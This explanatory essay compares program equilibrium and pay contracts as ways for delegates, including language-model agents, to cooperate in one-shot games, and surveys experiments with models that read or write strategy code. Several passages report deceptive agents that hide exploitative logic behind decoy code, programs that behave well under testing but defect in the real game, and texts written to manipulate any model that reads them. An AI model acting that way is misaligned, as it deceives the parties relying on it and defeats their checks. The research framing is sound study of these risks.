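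Ann's program can simulate Ben's by running it, without analysing how it works. Cooper and colleagues consider this the main practical advantage of simulation, because proving anything about a program such as a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Each run takes as long as Ben's program does, though, so if Ben's program searches for proofs, Ann's has to wait for the search.

The programs that imagine a repeated game can also have an infinite average running time, even though they finish with probability 1, because each level of simulation multiplies the number of runs. Most of these runs are duplicates, so if the computer stores and reuses each result, the average time becomes finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/*e*.

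Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient than proof. Critch and colleagues replied that a well-designed proof search could be faster, because a single proof can replace a long chain of programs running each other. For the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, the case for simulation is currently clearer, since it needs only about ten runs on average when *e* is 0.1.

### Compared with pay for outcomes

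Under an outcome-based contract, Ann's delegate can predict what Ben's delegate will do from the terms of that delegate's pay, without a proof search or a simulation. The court only has to establish which moves the delegates made. In a game with two possible moves on each side, this takes very little calculation, although Ann has to pay a wage.

Under target contracts, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria between the delegates, and nothing in the contracts determines which one occurs. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection also appears consistent with their programs. Two copies of Oesterheld's program also cooperate, because every chain of simulations ends with a program that cooperates without running another simulation.

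The programs also respond differently to an opponent who defects occasionally. If a bonus for mutual cooperation leads Ann's delegate to tolerate a 10 per cent chance of defection, Ben can average almost 3.2. Oesterheld's program reduces its cooperation in proportion to any reduction in Ben's. With *e* at 0.1, if Ben's program defects 10 per cent of the time, Ann's cooperates 91 per cent of the time and Ben averages 2.92, less than the 3 he would have got by always cooperating.

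Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could cooperate like DUPOC without a contract. Each would inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and both would then sign a statement predicting they will cooperate. The statement carries no penalty, so it works only if each organisation already has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. Ann and Ben have no such policy when they play in person, because each would rather defect against a cooperator. A target contract removes that temptation for their delegates, and the court can enforce it without knowing how either delegate reached a decision.

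## Which arrangement suits agents that can inspect each other

If Ann and Ben can inspect each other's agents before the game, they may not need a court to examine the moves afterwards. The case for programs then rests on four premises:

1. Each side can read the other's code.
2. The code determines the move.
3. Nobody can change the code after the other side has read it.
4. The reader can work out what the code will do.

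If all four conditions hold, Ann's program can cooperate exactly when Ben's will. Ben then gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects, and nobody has to pay a delegate or prove anything to a judge. If any condition fails, Ben may be able to present a program that looks cooperative, defect anyway and get 5.

The prediction does not have to be perfect. Suppose Ann's program predicts the move of Ben's program correctly with probability *c*, and makes the same move it predicts. Ben averages 3*c* if his program cooperates. If it defects, he averages *c* + 5(1 − *c*), or 5 − 4*c*. Cooperating is at least as good for him when *c* is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

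### Three pairs of agents

Two short scripts on one neutral host come closest to meeting all four premises. The host shows each script the other's text, keeps both files fixed and runs them. The scripts can compare texts, search for a proof or run each other.

A script's code determines its move only if the script uses no outside input. Ben's script might cooperate if a web page he controls shows the word "yes", and defect otherwise. Ann's program can read every line of the script without being able to predict the move, and Ben can edit the page at the last moment. The host therefore has to block such inputs or fix them in advance.

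Prediction is also difficult if players may submit any script. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The three best entries ignored that code and played at random.

Suppose Ann and Ben each instruct a language model, which writes a program and submits it. If the program alone determines the move, the other side does not need to understand the model, just as it does not need to understand Ann when she writes her own program. But if the model can overrule the program, or makes the move itself, the code the other side must inspect includes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can read those the way one reads a script.

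A program can also ask an AI model for advice. Glass expects that a practical program today would send the opponent's code to a model and act on the model's summary. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models this way, to approximately interpret the other side's code. Asking a model makes it easier for the program to predict its opponent, but makes the program itself harder to predict.

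Two firms with human managers are a much worse fit for program equilibrium. A firm can publish its rules and its managers' contracts, but not what a manager intends. The rules don't determine what a manager does either, since Huck and colleagues found that managers chose outputs that did not maximise their pay. A private conversation can also change a manager's plan after everyone has read the rules. But pay gives a rough idea of what a manager will do, and a court can examine the firm's output afterwards.

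| Premise | Two scripts on one host | Two language models that submit code | Two firms with human managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each side can read the code** | Yes | Yes, but not the model that wrote it | Rules and contracts only |
| **The code determines the move** | Yes, without outside inputs | Only if the program has the last word | No |
| **Nobody can change it after reading** | If the host is honest | If the host is honest | Only if side deals come to light |
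| **The reader can predict the move** | By comparison, proof or simulation | Often | Roughly, from the managers' pay |

### Agents that see only part of each other

Many agents can be read only in part. Ann may know which company built Ben's agent, or may have asked it some questions, without having seen its code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A belief lists the programs the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each.

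A *transparency map* specifies what the other side believes after a player submits a given program. If the other side always learns exactly which program was submitted, the result is the ordinary program game. If every program leads to the same belief, the players learn nothing about each other and are effectively back in the original game.

Each program also needs a rule for acting on its belief. Duclaux and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the opponents the program would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. The program cooperates if the total reaches a set level, which they call its *caution*.

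Suppose Ann submits a version of DUPOC, the program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Her version assigns probability 0.8 to Ben having submitted DUPOC too, and 0.2 to his having submitted a program that always defects. It cooperates if it requires a 0.7 probability that Ben's program will cooperate, and defects if it requires 0.9. Unlike the original DUPOC, the version with the lower threshold can be exploited, because Ben may have submitted the program that always defects.

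Partial information helps only if it reveals something about the move. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they submit, any belief it receives and any move, another program would make that move and look identical to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each submits one definite program lead to exactly the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria in definite moves, so these programs support no cooperation beyond what the original game already allowed.

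If two programs cooperate with each other, Ann can replace hers with one that defects but looks the same. Ben's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Ann gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every outcome in which a player would gain by changing their move alone, which leaves only mutual defection. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how much the players can see.

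In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. If only Ann has them, a one-player version of the theorem implies that she defects in every such equilibrium. Ben would then get 0 by cooperating, but he can get 1 by always defecting, so he defects too.

Testing an agent does not necessarily solve the problem. If Ben tests Ann's program on a list of cases, she can submit one that behaves well on those cases but defects in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can deter this only if the program cannot tell a test from the real game. Simulation has the same requirement.

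Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that an extra signal can improve a pay contract only if it adds information about what the worker did. The comparison also applies to Ann's delegate. A secret side payment changes the delegate's move without changing the public contract, so it is an undetectable deviation. A rule that exposed side payments would therefore help Ben, but publishing more of the contract would not.

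### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with a library of eight programs. Two of them always make the same move, two are DUPOC and CUPOD, and the other four run the opponent against simple test programs and respond to what it does. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator scored 3, and the cooperator scored −1.

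When programs could fully inspect each other, there were three groups of equilibria. Both players cooperated for certain in one group, with probability 11/18 in another, and never in the last. DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submitted it with probability at least 1/9.

To see which equilibria players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. The results of two pairings depend on the open question about proof length that also affects PrudentBot. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation under one answer to that question, and 959 did under the other.

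The researchers then limited how much the programs could learn about each other. They defined the *transparency level* as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, identifying the opponent takes three yes-or-no questions, or 3 bits of information. A transparency level of 0.5 leaves an average of 1.5 bits of uncertainty.

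They tested two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals tend to confuse programs that make the same moves against most opponents, while syntactic signals tend to confuse programs with similarly structured code. For each kind, the table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
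| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, at a transparency level of 0.47 every equilibrium led to mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

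More cautious programs need more information about their opponents to cooperate, and programs that require certainty cooperate only under full transparency. But players using moderately cautious programs could cooperate even when the signal removed less than half of the uncertainty.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on the open question about proof length. If that question is answered the other way, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency always helps in general, because a clearer signal changes how the programs behave.

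### Can language models read strategic code?

Inspecting another agent's code is of little use to an agent that cannot understand it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested language models on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which came from a public library and averaged 76 lines of Python. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers then ran the strategies to check the predictions.

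A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following its logic. To test for this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made one version of the code without comments or meaningful strategy names, and another with variable and function names scrambled as well.

| Correct predictions | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
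| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step** | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best model, o4-mini, lost only 3.4 percentage points when all the names were meaningless, so it must have relied mainly on the logic. Small models lost more. Reasoning step by step often made a bigger difference than the names. It raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involve random choices.

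These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Even o4-mini's 84.2 per cent is well above the 71 per cent at which Ben does better by cooperating, but that threshold applies only if Ann's program is equally accurate whatever Ben submits. Ben needs just one defecting program that the reader mistakes for a cooperator, and he can look for it by testing candidates on a copy of the same model. The strategies in the library were not designed to fool a reader, so the average score is weak evidence of how a model would cope with one that was.

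### Agents that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents play against each other by writing code. All the agents used the model Kimi K2, with different instructions. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents were told to do the same, but as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent through the logic or presentation of their code.

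The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing, and each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and then wrote a new one of its own. The programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each could read the other's current code.

Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally earned most when paired with a cooperative agent. Cooperative agents earned only moderately less against selfish and deceptive opponents than against each other. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not do substantially better than their opponents.

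Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population would evolve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. They repeated the experiment with a game in which players collect coins on a grid and lose two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour. In this game, selfish agents took over whatever the starting mixture.

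One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to hide a search through the opponent's possible replies behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. The program it submitted contained neither, and any careful reader could have found the search. A stronger model might carry out such a plan more successfully.

It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs analysed their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and relied on rules like tit for tat, which work because the players meet repeatedly. Ann and Ben play only once, so their programs could not use such rules.

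A smaller experiment is relevant to the problem of different wordings. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that would cooperate with similar programs. The programs judged similarity with simple tools such as keyword searches. In ten matches of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, no opponent tried to exploit them by including the right keywords and then defecting.

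Readable code can also help an attacker. In *RevengeBench* (2026), five models wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent in competitive games such as Robocode. Seeing the opponent's code, or an imperfect reconstruction of it, gave them an advantage. The models that did worst without this information gained the most from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an attacker could exploit CUPOD this way, but not DUPOC or the exact-match program.

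### Newer tests with language models

Glass tested strategies written in plain language instead of code. In his game, one player either splits a sum equally with another or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' strategies, then applies the first player's strategy to make the decision. Each pair plays twice, with the roles reversed the second time, and the combined payoffs have the same order as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

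Among nine strategies, sharing with exactly those players who would share in return scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored lowest, with 40.4. Two other models repeated the 81 decisions and matched the first model on 79 and 78 of them.

A language model that reads for meaning is unlikely to stop cooperating because Ben has added a comment. But it can misread a strategy, as Glass notes, whereas a text comparison cannot. Ben might also try to manipulate the model. A commenter on *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an online invitation to take part in the experiment, predicts that the most successful entries would be texts that sway any model that reads them, regardless of the other player's strategy. The close agreement between the three models does not rule this out, because a manipulative text might sway all three.

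Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models much less information. Each model saw only a percentage score for its similarity to the other player before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the score rose from 0 to 100 per cent, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent.

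Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. If Ann reasons this way and the probability is *s*, she expects 3*s* from cooperating and 5 − 4*s* from defecting, so she cooperates when *s* is above 71 per cent, the same threshold as before. This reasoning is controversial because Ann's choice does not cause Ben's. GPT-5.4 mini, which tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, defected even at 100 per cent.

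Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores even when the scores were random noise. A random score is unrelated to an agent's behaviour, so Ben could switch to an agent that defects without affecting the score Ann's agent sees. If Ann's agent cooperates because of that score, Ben can easily exploit it.

None of these experiments compares programs with contracts. The closest is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave six language models several aids to cooperation in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. One aid was a contract that set payments between the players for particular moves. Another was a mediator, a third party that could move on a player's behalf. The mediator followed a public plan that depended on which other players had also handed over their moves, much as the flexible divorce lawyers respond to each other. The models proposed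 the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

The models' payoffs averaged 0.07 without any aid, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a shift towards the more successful models, payoffs rose almost to 1 with either aid. Weaker models benefited less. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.24 with mediators and 0.45 with contracts.

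These models could not read each other's code or weights, and contracts still worked well. But conditions in the experiment were ideal for contracts, because the software knew every move and made every payment. The models also had instructions to maximise their points, so payments could influence their choices. A pay contract won't influence an AI delegate in this way unless the delegate's instructions or training make it pursue the reward.

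### Delegates with conditional instructions

Ann and Ben can also combine the two arrangements by appointing delegates who use their own judgement but whose instructions depend on the other side's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates this with two countries that compete for a piece of land. Each country trusts its delegate to negotiate well, but neither can predict what the delegates will do.

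Suppose each delegate can demand the land or give way, and both have armies behind them. If both demand it, they fight a war. The countries would do better if the armies stayed at home:

| Payoffs of the two countries | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the land** | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
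| **Both give way** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Simply removing the armies would change how the delegates negotiate. Without the risk of war, each delegate does better by demanding the land whatever the other does, so both demand it and each country gets 1. A country that expected the other to give way would refuse this deal, because it would expect to get 2 by keeping its army.

The countries can avoid this by giving their delegates conditional instructions. If the other delegate has matching instructions, each delegate leaves the army at home but negotiates as though two demands would still lead to war. Otherwise, it negotiates as usual. The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. The outcome changes only if they would have fought a war, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −5. Neither country has to predict the outcome to see that it cannot lose from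 the arrangement.

The condition on matching instructions works like a program that reads another program, while the delegates supply judgement that would be hard to script. An enforcer can check whether the armies stayed at home much more easily than whether a delegate negotiates as though war were still possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore looked for commitments that others can verify afterwards.

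Language-model agents could divide the work in a similar way. The models could negotiate whatever the players leave open. A short program on a neutral host could check that both sides had accepted the same rules, hold their deposits and make the final move. Each side would need to read only the short program, not the other side's model.

### Conditions that favour each arrangement

| | Contracts have the advantage when | Programs have the advantage when |
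|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Nobody can read how they decide | The readable code settles the move |
| **Outcomes** | A court can verify them | The host can carry out the move itself |
| **Enforcer** | Both sides trust the court | Both sides trust the host |
| **Hidden changes** | Side deals would come to light | The host keeps the files fixed |
| **Stakes and speed** | The gain covers wages and possible legal costs | The gain is small or the decision is urgent |

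Programs are better if both columns describe the situation, because they can prevent a loss that a court could only compensate for. If Ann's program recognises a defector, it defects and she gets 1. With a contract, she might get 0 and then have to sue for the rest.

In the running example, an agreement to cooperate, backed by damages of 3, deters Ben from defecting if the chance that he will have to pay is more than two thirds. Inspection deters him if Ann's program judges his correctly at least five times out of seven. Two firms may well have a court that is reliable enough but no way to inspect each other that accurately. Two scripts that run in milliseconds are likely to be able to inspect each other accurately enough but to lack a reliable enough court.

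The players can also combine inspection with an enforced contract, which can make cooperation the better choice even if neither method is reliable enough alone. Suppose Ann's program judges Ben's correctly 60 per cent of the time, and a court awards damages of 3 in half of the cases where only one side defected. With inspection alone, Ben averages 1.8 by cooperating and 2.6 by defecting. With the court alone, he averages 3 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting. With both, he averages 2.4 by cooperating, because he can sue when Ann's program wrongly defects, and 2 by defecting.
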